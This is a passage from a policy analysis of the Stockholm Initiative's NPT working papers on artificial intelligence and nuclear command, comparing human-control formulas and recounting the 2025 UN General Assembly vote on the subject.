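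Of the five nuclear-weapon states, only Russia and China spoke at this meeting, and neither mentioned AI. Russia's delegate objected to language on Ukraine's nuclear plants and on Syria, and China's delegate wanted the summary to include its complaints about missile defence and the plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) adds that Russia insisted on a footnote saying the summary was not a consensus document. The five states had little reason to contest the sentence on AI, since it was not binding and reported only what "some" parties wanted.

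### Changes in membership and alliances

Indonesia and New Zealand belonged to the group in 2020 but are not among the 14 names on the 2024 paper. They still supported the revised risk reduction package on 12 August 2022, so they dropped off the list of members during the next 21 months. The paper does not mention their departure.

Both countries were also active in groups that take a harder line against nuclear deterrence. In Geneva, Indonesia spoke for the Non-Aligned parties, the largest group in the treaty, and said that relying on an ally's nuclear weapons went against the treaty's spirit and objectives. New Zealand submitted a paper for the New Agenda Coalition, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2024 NPT Preparatory Committee*, and rejected any distinction between "responsible" and "irresponsible" nuclear threats. Both countries had these ties while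 they were members of the Initiative, so the ties do not explain why they left when they did. A dispute over the war in Ukraine would not account for both departures either, because New Zealand joined the Initiative's 2022 statement condemning the invasion and Indonesia did not.

Meanwhile Finland joined NATO in April 2023, and Sweden, which had founded the group, joined in March 2024, less than three months before the new paper. Taheran had counted seven of the original 16 members as relying on American nuclear forces. Counted the same way, nine of the 14 members did by May 2024. The other five were Argentina, Ethiopia, Jordan, Kazakhstan and Switzerland. Kazakhstan, which belongs to a Russian-led military alliance, was the only party to the TPNW left in the group.

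Critics think governments under nuclear protection are badly placed to press others to disarm. Reaching Critical Will calls such governments "nuclear-complicit" and wants them to reject the use of nuclear weapons on their behalf. Some governments made a milder version of the argument in Geneva, saying that alliances based on nuclear weapons made the allies less willing to create nuclear-weapon-free zones or to agree a treaty on security assurances, according to the NPT Preparatory Committee's summary. Some also asked those allies to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their doctrines, and suggested that the committee discuss their national reports along with those of the nuclear-weapon states. Others replied that the NPT has only two categories of states, nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon. Defenders of the alliances added that American protection discourages allies from building their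 own nuclear weapons.

Critics can point to the group's paper, in which the members ask the nuclear-weapon states to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their doctrines but do not ask the same of allies that depend on those weapons. Most of the group's members are such allies.

The criticism is weaker when applied to technology. An ally has a strong interest in the United States protecting its warning systems from hackers and keeping people in charge of decisions, because a mistaken launch could draw the ally into a nuclear war. It can ask for these safeguards without giving up American protection. But it might hesitate to support a restriction that the United States opposed, particularly if it thought the restriction would weaken deterrence.

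Ann Linde had given the group's answer in 2020, when she said that a mixed membership had credibility if it could bridge its own differences. Allied governments can also raise these subjects in Washington as friends. But they have no similar access to Moscow or Beijing, and by 2024 the group had fewer of the disagreements it claimed to bridge. It could still present itself as a meeting place for allies, neutral Switzerland and countries from several regions, though it had less claim than before to speak for opponents of deterrence.

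### Biden and Xi on human control

On 16 November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Stockholm group had not yet proposed this. The two presidents also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI and to develop it prudently and responsibly.

Xi accepted the principle of human control in Lima, where it came without the condemnation of Russia and the arms control demands that had accompanied it in the 2022 paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. This suggests that China had stayed out of that paper for reasons other than opposition to human control. Russia was now the only one of the five that had not made a similar commitment.

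Biden and Xi promised less than the three Western governments had, because the Lima statement covers only the decision, not the actions that inform or execute it. A state could comply while using AI to detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, as long as a leader gave the final approval. It could also automate sending the order to its forces.

The statement was political and had no legal force. It did not define human control, ban AI from warning or command systems, provide a way to check what either country was doing, or set up further talks on the subject. Biden had about nine weeks left in office, so any American follow-up would depend on Donald Trump's administration.

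## The 2025 working paper on emerging technologies

The Stockholm Initiative first called for human control of nuclear weapons in April 2025, five months after Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in Lima. The call appears in *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025), the group's only working paper devoted to technology. The 14 governments that sponsored the 2024 paper also sponsored this one, dated 25 April, three days before the Preparatory Committee opened its last session before the 2026 review conference. Its five pages cover the dangers and then the benefits of AI, cyber capabilities and space technology, and end with nine paragraphs of recommendations.

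The NPT does not mention computers, so the group had to explain why a review conference should discuss them. It argued that managing emerging technologies is "not a direct implementation of article VI" but "can play a supportive role". In the risk reduction package, it had gone further and called risk reduction "part of nuclear disarmament". Governments that feared risk reduction would replace disarmament could accept the new wording more easily, but it also gave them a reason to treat the subject as secondary.

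The group also said that "a call was made" at the 2022 conference for more dialogue on "the potential implications of emerging technologies". The second quotation matches wording in the president's final text, but the group did not mention that the conference never adopted that text.

### How the technologies could cause a mistake

The group had named AI as a subject for talks in earlier papers, but the 2025 working paper was the first to explain what could go wrong and to mention AI and command systems in the same sentence. It warned that AI in nuclear weapons systems and nuclear decision-making could "inadvertently contribute to misinterpretations", and gave four possible causes.

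The working paper names four AI risks: design flaws, bias in the data or the algorithm, misuse (including malicious use), and the way AI might interact with "the complex dynamics" of conflicts. The group gave no examples, but one design flaw would be software that treats a gap in its data as a sign of attack. In a European Leadership Network brief published the same month, Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025) describe a system that mistakes a routine military exercise for preparations to attack, and an adversary that feeds a warning system data designed to fool it. Conflict makes both problems worse, because forces move in unusual ways during a crisis and each side has more reason to deceive the other.

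The group's working paper does not address how operators use AI systems, an important omission because the group's main remedy is to keep people in control. Pogrebna and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency of operators to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it. Many AI models' conclusions also cannot be clearly explained, so an officer may be unable to tell a sound alert from a faulty one.

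On cyber threats, the group restored the reference to command systems that had been missing since the Berlin stepping stones. It warned that intruders could manipulate, disrupt or disable parts of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It gave the example of a falsified warning signal or altered data that makes leaders wrongly believe they face an "imminent attack".

The passage on space covers weapons and tools that can damage or disrupt satellites. Many NC3 systems rely on satellites for early warning, navigation and secure communications, so an attack on them could leave a government unable to follow events in a crisis. Some of these satellites also serve conventional forces, but the paper does not mention entanglement, which the ministers in Berlin had wanted the nuclear-weapon states to reverse. It also omits alert levels and the Berlin request for longer decision times,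 though the group declared that its earlier papers were still valid.

### Benefits for verification and safeguards

The group wrote six paragraphs on the benefits of technology and four on its risks. Most of the benefits concern verification, or checking that states keep their agreements. Remote sensors could send data in real time and reduce the need for inspectors to visit a site. AI could search satellite images and other data for signs of a treaty violation or a secret nuclear programme, and could model the effects of different arms reductions. Satellites already track missile movements and nuclear facilities, and the group hoped that shared commercial images would let more governments see the evidence.

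The group also saw uses for AI in safeguards, the inspections by which the IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It listed automation, data analysis and anomaly detection as ways to improve the agency's monitoring. The word "automation" appears nowhere else in the paper, and the group never named it as a danger in nuclear command, though its demand for human control implies a limit on automation there.

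AI that searches for secret nuclear sites can go wrong for the same reasons as AI that searches for missile launches. The group did not discuss this problem, but it is less worrying because analysts can spend weeks checking a suspicious building and inspectors can ask to visit it, whereas a missile warning allows only minutes. The proposal to rely less on inspections would weaken these checks, because a satellite cannot see inside a building and an intruder could tamper with a remote sensor.

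### The requests

The first recommendation is a dialogue among nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states to "understand and minimize potential vulnerabilities emerging from disruptive technologies". The group took most of this phrase from its own stepping stones of 2020, and "understand and minimize" also appeared in the stronger draft sentence of 2022 that Heather Williams quoted. The rest of the recommendation, on how certain technologies might lessen risks, comes from the package. The group had used the neutral word "impact" in 2024, but it was now again asking states to reduce a danger.

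The 2025 working paper also encouraged the five nuclear-weapon states to discuss, both through the P5 process and with other states, how technology affects their own nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems and decision-making. This wording tied the discussions to command systems, which the package had not done for its talks on AI.

The P5 process was an unpromising place to seek agreement. Bell (2024), in *Remarks at NPT PrepCom Side Event on Technological Complexity and Nuclear Reduction*, recounts that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, put several proposals to the five in 2023, including channels for crisis communication, a shared system for announcing missile launches, and keeping a "human-in-the-loop" in nuclear command. By July 2024 the five had reached no consensus on them. The Stockholm group wanted the five to identify measures "through a common framework"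 but did not describe one or suggest how to overcome the lack of consensus.

Berghofer (2025), in *Guarding the unthinkable*, proposes starting more modestly, with a glossary in which the five nuclear-weapon states explain what they mean by terms such as "fail-safe", which does not translate easily into Chinese or Russian. That may have been about as much as the five could do together in 2025.

The group also asked all parties, and the nuclear-weapon states in particular, to report regularly on "concrete steps" against the risks of emerging technologies, but it did not propose a format. Governments could fill a report with lists of conferences they attended, or refuse to write one, saying that details of command systems are secret. In *Reducing Nuclear Risks*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Isabelle Williams (2026) proposes that researchers first collect what nuclear-armed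 states have already published about managing these risks, and that governments then use it to develop a voluntary template. To avoid revealing secrets, states would report on their procedures, such as who must approve new software, without describing the software itself.

The group used its firmest wording in two other requests, writing that the nuclear-weapon states "should commit" not to interfere with other states' NC3 systems and to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. On most subjects in the 2021 package, it had only wanted the conference to "encourage" these states.

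### What each formula on human control would cover

The group worded its demand for human control in three ways. In paragraph 7, it proposed that the nuclear-weapon states jointly promise to keep people in charge of "decisions that could lead to the use of a nuclear weapon". In paragraph 8, it wrote that decisions about "deployment or employment" must always remain with humans. The formal recommendation, in paragraph 24, covers "decisions to use nuclear weapons".

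These differences would matter in a crisis. Suppose an AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports that missiles are on their way. It recommends a response, and the leader has about ten minutes to decide whether to approve it. If the leader approves, automated equipment sends the order to the forces.

Paragraph 24, like the Lima statement, would require only the leader's approval. With that approval, a government would meet the requirement even if the alarm was false and no officer had looked at the evidence.

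Paragraph 8 adds "deployment", so a person would also have to decide whether to move weapons into position, for example by dispersing bombers after the first alert. This is useful because an adversary could interpret such a move as preparation for a strike. But the paragraph would not restrict the warning system either.

Paragraph 7 of the 2025 working paper might require people to control the judgements made in a nuclear warning system, if those judgements count as decisions. A judgement that an attack is under way "could lead to" the use of a nuclear weapon, and so could a judgement that the alarm is serious enough to wake the leader. A government that wanted to automate its warning system would reply that the software supplies information and does not make decisions.

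That reply is harder to make about the 2022 commitment by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, because the commitment covers actions "critical to informing and executing" the decision, which include detecting an attack and sending the order. Bell, speaking for the State Department, called it a "clear red line" on the use of AI and automation. The line is less clear than she suggested, because the three governments did not define "critical", but the commitment is the only one of these texts that plainly applies to the warning system.

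| Formula | AI that reports the attack | Approval of the reply | Equipment that sends the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 7: decisions that "could lead to" use | Restricted if reporting an attack counts as a decision | A person must control it | Probably unrestricted |
| Paragraph 8: "deployment or employment" | Unrestricted | A person must decide, and must also decide on moving weapons | Unrestricted |
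| Paragraph 24: decisions "to use" | Unrestricted | A person must control it | Unrestricted |
| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022 | Restricted where critical to "informing" the decision | Assumed rather than stated | Restricted where critical to "executing" it |
| United States and China, 2024 | Unrestricted | A person must control it | Unrestricted |

Paragraph 24 leaves some cases open even for the final decision. A government might programme its system to launch unless the leader cancelled within five minutes, and argue that the leader had control throughout. Or it might order in advance that its forces fire if certain sensors registered an explosion, and argue that people had made the decision when they wrote the rule. The first arrangement would be harder to reconcile with paragraph 8, because the weapons would be launched without anyone having decided to use them.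 Either arrangement would be hard to reconcile with the 2022 commitment, since a machine would carry out the launch.

Under paragraph 24, a state could replace the officer who assesses missile warnings with software and still comply. A false alarm in September 1983 shows why human judgment matters at this stage. Soviet satellites reported a handful of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and no political leader had to make a decision.

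In the same paragraph, the group welcomed the wider 2022 commitment but did not ask Russia and China to adopt it. The group also paraphrased it as a commitment to human "involvement", omitting "control". It probably chose the narrower formula for its request because that seemed obtainable. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states had already accepted human control over the decision itself, so if asked to "commit or reaffirm", only Russia would have had to make a new commitment. Asking for the wider version would have meant reopening the subject with China as well.

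### How much a warning proves

The leader in this example must also judge how likely the warning is to be correct. An illustrative calculation shows why even a very accurate system can be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm.

Suppose that one in a million of the events the system examines is a real attack. The other events are things like satellite launches, missile tests, exercises and sensor faults. The system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1 per cent of harmless events. In a million events it will then correctly report, on average, 0.99 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The probability that an alarm is real is:

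(0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

About one alarm in a thousand would therefore be real. A leader who heard that the system was "99 per cent accurate" might assume that an attack was almost certain. This mistake is common in other fields, such as screening for rare diseases, and comes from forgetting how rare the attack or disease is.

Improving detection barely helps, because even if the system caught every real attack, only about 0.1 per cent of alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If the false alarm rate were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, about half of all alarms would be real. Adding a second warning system with the original error rates would have much the same effect if both had to indicate an attack and their errors were independent. This is a strong argument for comparing satellite and radar data before trusting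 either. The benefit would largely disappear if one AI model processed the data from both, or if an intruder corrupted a network the two systems shared.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. No state has suffered a nuclear missile attack, so the share of real attacks among warnings may be far below one in a million in peacetime. That share would be higher in a severe crisis. If one event in a thousand were an attack, about half of the same system's alarms would be real. A leader therefore cannot use a single figure for all circumstances and has to judge how dangerous the situation was before the alarm sounded.

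The calculation also treats every alarm as a yes or no. Real warnings carry more information, such as the number of missiles and where they came from, and this kind of information made Petrov doubt the warning he received. The calculation doesn't allow for deception either. An adversary who can forge a signal can choose when the false alarm happens, and would probably choose a moment when the leader was ready to believe it. The calculation also leaves out what people do with the warning and the consequences of ignoring a real one.

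Pogrebna and colleagues doubt that probability models suit nuclear crises, because there are few past cases to learn from and leaders' biases and misperceptions are hard to model statistically. This is a good objection to using such models to predict the chance of nuclear war, but a weaker one to the narrower point that a low error rate does not make an alarm trustworthy when attacks are extremely rare. A rule on human control can help only if somebody has the time, evidence and authority to doubt the machine, and paragraph 24 provides only for the authority.

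### A pledge not to interfere with command systems

In paragraph 21, the group asked the nuclear-weapon states to commit to refraining from "any attacks or interference" in other states' NC3 systems. It had not made this request in any earlier joint paper, although Sweden had proposed similar agreements in 2019. Iore (2025) writes in *Attacking the Brain* that no agreement stops states from targeting the systems their rivals need to see an attack and respond.

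Non-governmental American and Russian specialists had already proposed something similar in a dialogue in 2020 and 2021, as presented in NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023). They wanted both countries to refrain from interfering with nuclear weapons and related systems, expressly including delivery and warning systems. The Stockholm group mentioned only NC3. That probably includes warning, since the Nautilus Institute's *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* (2026) lists detection, warning and attack assessment among NC3's functions, but the group's wording leaves states free to dispute it.

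"Interference" is harder to define. Destroying a warning satellite, jamming a command link or changing data in a radar network would clearly qualify, but secretly copying data might not. Yet a government that finds an intruder in its command network may be unable to tell whether the intruder is there to copy data or to sabotage the network. The NTI dialogue considered a case in which one side discovers an intrusion meant only to collect information and mistakes it for a hidden "time bomb". A pledge that allowed spying would leave this danger in place, but none of the five is likely to accept a ban, because it would require their intelligence agencies to stop watching their rivals' most dangerous forces.

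In *NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability*, Cleobury and Mennesson (2025) argue for a commitment not to target satellites that serve NC3. They acknowledge that many of these satellites are secret national assets that governments have not identified as part of NC3. A state cannot reliably avoid targeting such satellites if it does not know they serve NC3. Publishing a list would help a careful adversary avoid them, but it would also help a hostile one choose its targets. An owner might also list ordinary military satellites to shield them in a conventional war. Cleobury and Mennesson suggest beginning at the UN talks on responsible behaviour in space, where states could recognise NC3 satellites as "assets of special value".

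States could probably verify only part of the pledge. Other countries can track the debris from a destroyed satellite, and operators can often detect jamming, but a cyber intrusion may leave no visible trace for years. Inspectors would need access to the victim's most secret networks to confirm that nobody had broken in, and to a potential attacker's intelligence agencies to be sure that nobody was planning to. Even a government that found malicious code might blame the wrong country, because a third party could have planted it. The American and Russian specialists concluded that verifying measures in this field with high confidence "may be very difficult, or even impossible".

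The 2025 working paper still supported measures that outsiders could not check, and proposed one that a government could adopt alone. Any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent would need approval at the same level as the use of nuclear weapons. A president would have to weigh the danger personally, and no military or intelligence unit could take the risk without the president's knowledge. The rule would reduce the chance of an accidental provocation even if rivals did not believe it was being followed.

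The case against an unverifiable pledge is that it restrains only governments that mean to keep it. A state that hopes to limit the damage from a nuclear war by blinding its opponent has a military reason to keep that ability, and could sign the pledge while continuing to prepare. The case for the pledge is that each side has an interest in the other's leaders trusting their own warning systems, since a leader who has lost contact with their forces may fire early. The pledge would be most useful for keeping peacetime operations and limited wars away from nuclear command, but would do little to protect against a government that had already decided to strike first.

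Threats of retaliation are the existing deterrent. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States warned that it could consider using nuclear weapons in response to attacks on command or warning systems, according to a policy brief from Deep Cuts, an arms control project. Such a threat may discourage attacks, but it is dangerous when the attacker's identity is uncertain. The American and Russian specialists wanted both countries to drop policies that threaten nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack. The Stockholm group took no position on this.

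The pledge would have bound only the five nuclear-weapon states, so it would not have restrained North Korea, a criminal group or the sponsors themselves. It would, however, have protected every other state's command system, including those of India and Pakistan. In the paper's last paragraph, the group also called on all states to observe the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit. Observing the treaty would not prevent a cyberattack or a conventional missile strike on a warning satellite, so protection against those depended on the NC3 pledge.

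### Fail-safe reviews

The group also encouraged nuclear-weapon states to carry out fail-safe reviews if they had not yet done so. In such a review, a state examines its own nuclear forces for weaknesses that could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The term "fail-safe" came into nuclear planning in the 1950s. Berghofer quotes a 1958 US Air Force memorandum describing a plan under which bombers could take off on warning but would not continue to their targets without a further order. If communications failed, the bombers would turn back.

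Such reviews are attractive because a state can conduct them alone. Andreasen (2024) points out in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* that they need no treaty or verification. They could also address the part of the problem that paragraph 24 does not cover, because reviewers can examine warning software as well as the leader's decision.

The group asked for "independent reviews of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and related systems" to "comprehensively address existing and forecasted threats". Bell had described the latest American review in nearly the same terms in her July 2024 speech, including the unusual phrase "existing and forecasted threats". The German foreign ministry had helped to host the event where she spoke, and Germany belongs to the Stockholm group. The first part of the wording also resembles the American law that ordered the review,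 so the group may have drawn on more than one source. Still, the similarity is good evidence that the group was recommending American practice to the other four.

Berghofer finds that only the United States is known to have carried out comprehensive reviews of this kind, and it has done two. Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, chaired the committee for the first, which reported in 1992. The government has released only a redacted version of the report, which NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes. The committee examined whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and carry out an authorised order promptly. These aims conflict because each added safeguard against unauthorised use can also fail or delay an authorised order.

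The committee considered two technical safeguards in detail. Coded control devices would prevent a submarine's crew from launching its missiles without a code from outside. Post-launch destruct devices would let the United States destroy one of its own missiles in flight after a mistaken launch. The committee also looked at personnel screening, joint warning of missile launches with Russia, and a shared vocabulary for command and control. A paragraph on measures with China remains entirely secret.

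Andreasen, who served on the US National Security Council staff in the 1990s, credits the review with more than 50 steps to prevent nuclear mistakes. Much less can be confirmed from public records. NTI found compelling evidence that the US Navy added coded devices to its ballistic missile submarines, finishing in 1996 or 1997. It found little information about what happened to the proposals for destruct devices or for most other parts of the command system.

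Congress ordered another review in a defence law for 2022, citing new cyber, space and information threats. According to NTI's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the review covered nuclear weapons, NC3 and the systems that detect and assess an attack, and its aims included preventing mistaken use after a false warning. That would include the AI system in the example above. NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* states that the reviewers finished in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. In October 2025 Berghofer assumed that the briefing had not yet taken place, and noted that the Trump administration had not commented publicly on the review. Any findings on AI are not public.

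France and Britain have related arrangements under other names. French law sets out a system of government control that separates the people responsible for securing nuclear weapons from those who would carry out an order to use them. The government reports on the system to parliament and last updated it substantially in 2024, to deal with threats to information systems. French officials tend to reject the term "fail-safe" because they regard their system as specific to France. Britain has a group that appears to monitor the vulnerability of its whole nuclear force, but Berghofer describes it as surrounded by secrecy. She identifies no comparable public account from Russia or China. NTI has held workshops on fail-safe reviews with experts and officials from several countries, including China, India and Pakistan, but does not list Russia.

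Berghofer summarises the Stockholm group as calling for regular reviews. The text is weaker, since a state that had ever completed one review would have met the request. The United States could have relied on its 1992 review, which predates most of the technologies the paper discusses. The group also asked for "independent" reviews without saying whom they should be independent of. It only welcomed "conversations" about national safety measures and did not ask states to publish any results. A government could therefore carry out a thorough review and keep all of it secret, and other states would not know whether anyone had examined the software that would warn its leader of an attack.

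## Reactions to the paper and the General Assembly vote, May 2025 to April 2026

The Preparatory Committee session for which the Stockholm Initiative wrote its technology paper ended on 9 May 2025 without agreed recommendations. Its chair, Harold Agyeman of Ghana, had circulated draft recommendations for the 2026 conference. Delegations were also negotiating a separate package to strengthen the review process. Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball (2025) report in *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting*, citing diplomatic sources, that this package came close to consensus. On the last day, some of the nuclear-weapon states, including China, disagreed over it, and the impasse ended efforts to agree on the recommendations.

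By this account, the recommendations failed because of a procedural dispute, not because of anything Agyeman had proposed on technology. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* put the blame more broadly on the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies, which it accused of refusing to disarm. The American delegation was less senior than in earlier years. According to Kuramitsu and colleagues, it repeated that President Trump was ready to talk to China and Russia about "denuclearization" and contrasted American openness about warhead numbers with Chinese secrecy.

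### What the chair recommended on technology

Agyeman sent his recommendations to the 2026 conference on his own initiative, as a working paper dated 15 May. In a note at the front of the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Recommandations formulées par la présidence de la troisième session du Comité préparatoire* (2025), he said that they did not prejudge any party's position.

In paragraph 18, on emerging technologies, Agyeman called for more awareness of their possibilities and risks, and for debate on how they could help disarmament. He also wanted the nuclear-weapon states to reaffirm, until all nuclear weapons are gone, that humans will keep control over decisions linked to the use of these weapons and their delivery systems. The chair's 2024 summary had not mentioned human control.

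"Linked to" is wider than the Stockholm group's formal request, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. An officer's judgement that an attack is under way is linked to nuclear use, but it is not a decision to use nuclear weapons. However, the phrase comes from the UN's French translation of an English original, so it is weak evidence of a difference in scope. "Reaffirm" is a more obvious problem because it implies an existing commitment, and Russia had not made one.

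Agyeman did not name AI in the paragraph. He also left out the group's proposals for fail-safe reviews and for a pledge not to interfere with other states' command systems. He did refer to the need for an international legal instrument on emerging technologies, which the group had not requested.

Agyeman could have taken the demand for human control from the group's paper, dated two weeks before the session closed. He could equally have taken it from Biden and Xi's statement in Lima or from the 2022 paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its appearance in his text is therefore weak evidence that the group influenced him. The paragraph was also mild compared with the rest of the document. Elsewhere, he asked the nuclear-weapon states to work on a legally binding promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which the Stockholm group had kept out of its own joint proposals.

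### Mexico's resolution

The UN General Assembly took up the subject that autumn. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, describes the result as the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the risks of AI in nuclear command. Mexico began consultations in July and submitted a draft in October. Assembly records list Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. Kazakhstan was the only Stockholm Initiative member among the six.

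The UN General Assembly makes its central request in the first paragraph of *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It "demands" that, until nuclear weapons are eliminated, "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems", including those that use AI. Despite the strong verb, General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations that do not bind governments.

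The General Assembly's demand is broader than the Stockholm group's formal request, which covers only decisions. It also applies to systems, so it would cover the equipment that sends a launch order, and the warning software if that counts as part of the command system. Its scope is closer to that of the 2022 commitment by the three Western nuclear powers. However, the Assembly did not define control or oversight, so a government could still argue that an officer watching a screen provides both.

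In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies stating that AI systems in nuclear command will stay under human control and "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Such a policy would be hard to reconcile with a launch rule programmed in advance, which the Stockholm wording had left open. States would also voluntarily tell "relevant forums" how they were applying the policy, without harming national security.

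In the third paragraph, the Assembly called for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be developed in several forums, including meetings of the parties to relevant treaties. The NPT review conference, due to open five months later, was an obvious candidate. The Assembly also put the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, in autumn 2026.

Mexico had made concessions to get the resolution this far. When it introduced the draft on 30 October, it assured other delegations that the text would cost nothing and set up no new process, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Egypt supported the resolution but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition while the nuclear-weapon states "still elected to turn their back".

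### How the members voted

The First Committee, where all UN members debate disarmament, approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2025). In separate votes on two paragraphs, it kept a passage in the preamble on the technical failings of AI by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions, and the paragraph placing the subject on the next session's agenda by 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions.

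The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations summary lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. It gives only totals for the votes in favour and the abstentions, though some governments explained their votes in committee.

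| State | Position on the resolution |
|---|---|
| **Stockholm Initiative members** | |
| Argentina | Against, in the full Assembly |
| Japan | Abstained, in committee |
| Kazakhstan | Original sponsor |
| Switzerland | For, in committee |
| Canada, Ethiopia, Finland, Germany, Jordan, the Netherlands, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden | Not among the nine opponents in the full Assembly |
| **Nuclear-weapon states** | |
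| China | Not among the nine opponents in the full Assembly |
| France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States | Against, in the full Assembly |

The 14 members jointly asked for human control in April but did not vote as a bloc six months later. One sponsored the resolution, one opposed it and one abstained.

Opposition was also concentrated among the nuclear-armed states, which were the subject of the resolution. Six of the nine voted against it in the full Assembly, and India and Pakistan had abstained in committee. At most one, China, can have voted in favour. NPT conferences work by consensus, so any one of the four nuclear-weapon states that voted no could have kept the same words out of a conference's final document.

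### Why signatories of the 2025 paper disagreed

Switzerland and Japan had similar complaints but reached different conclusions when they explained their committee votes on 3 November, in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

The Swiss delegate said the resolution raised legitimate concerns and praised Mexico for making it narrower and more balanced during the consultations. But Switzerland wanted more on how AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war, and thought the plans for further work were too vague. It also thought the text did not address how human control over nuclear weapons differs from human control over other weapons.

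Switzerland abstained on the preamble's passage that lists malfunction and intrusion among AI's inherent limitations. The Swiss delegate objected that this mixed up the general risks of digital systems with those specific to AI. The objection is fair, since a hacker can corrupt a radar network that contains no AI. The delegate also thought the passage might exaggerate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The more common concern is that an error would mislead the people making decisions.

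Japan called the subject important and thanked Mexico for its revisions, but abstained because it wanted a better balance between AI's risks and opportunities. This position is consistent with the Stockholm paper, which Japan had signed and in which the group discussed AI's benefits at length. The Assembly's resolution mentions benefits in one paragraph of the preamble, mainly in connection with verifying disarmament.

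Japan also relies on American nuclear weapons for its defence, and the United States opposed the resolution, which may have made abstaining more attractive. Australia has the same protection and made the same complaint about balance, yet it voted in favour. Its delegate said the resolution sent an "important demand signal" about human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Australia does not belong to the Stockholm group but had supported the group's risk reduction package. New Zealand, a former member, also voted in favour.

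Kazakhstan could not explain its vote because the Assembly's rules bar sponsors from doing so. As a party to the TPNW, it had an evident reason to support the text.

Argentina's vote is the hardest to reconcile with the 2025 paper. In April it had joined the group in writing that nuclear-weapon states should commit to human control, but in December it voted against a demand for much the same thing. Its delegate took the floor after the committee vote, but to explain Argentina's position on a Japanese resolution. There was some earlier sign of distance between Argentina and the group. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists 13 sponsors for a second Stockholm Initiative paper from the same session, on negative security assurances, and Argentina is the one member missing.

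### What the nuclear-weapon states objected to

France, speaking also for the United Kingdom and the United States, said in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the three could not support the resolution because it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They also repeated their 2022 commitment on human control, so the Trump administration endorsed a promise made under Biden.

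The three governments therefore voted against a demand they said they already met. Their stated reason does not fully explain this, because Switzerland, Australia, Japan and India said much the same about the benefits of AI, yet two of them voted for the resolution and two abstained. The three may have had further reasons for opposing it. Their own commitment leaves each government to judge its own compliance, whereas the resolution asks for published policies and information on how states carry them out.

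American policy on AI had also changed. Klare reports that the United States voted that autumn against a second resolution, on military AI in general, after supporting a similar one in 2024. The United States warned that the text could lead towards "a global governance regime" for AI. France and the United Kingdom were not among the five states that opposed this resolution, so their objection seems to have been to the Assembly's involvement in nuclear command rather than in military AI.

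Before the committee vote, Russia's delegate argued that states should not discuss AI in nuclear forces separately from strategic stability as a whole, and that the discussion belonged mainly to nuclear-armed states. He also called the resolution premature, saying that governments had not agreed on what AI or human control meant, so any commitment would be speculative and open to conflicting interpretations.

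The point about definitions is a good one, and Switzerland partly made it too, though it voted in favour. But the lack of definitions is a reason to negotiate them, as the Assembly proposed in the third paragraph of its resolution. Russia preferred talks among nuclear-armed states, which would have excluded the Stockholm group. Sethi and Samudra (2026) recount in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* that Russia kept to its position the following spring, objecting before the language on human control was removed from the review conference's draft.

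China addressed the committee on 30 October, but only about the Japanese resolution. It was not on the list of opponents, which fits with Xi's statement in Lima accepting human control. The Assembly noted that statement in the preamble.

India and Pakistan, which are not parties to the NPT, both told the committee that humans should take any decision to use nuclear weapons. India abstained because it thought AI might improve nuclear command and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology. Pakistan found the resolution too narrow, arguing that AI tools outside nuclear command, such as those that advise conventional forces, could also drive a crisis towards nuclear war. It added that states differ in how much they publish about their command systems. Some of the opponents probably held a similar view.

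With these statements, six of the nine nuclear-armed states had declared in some form that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The General Assembly vote showed that the six were very reluctant to let other governments build on those declarations.

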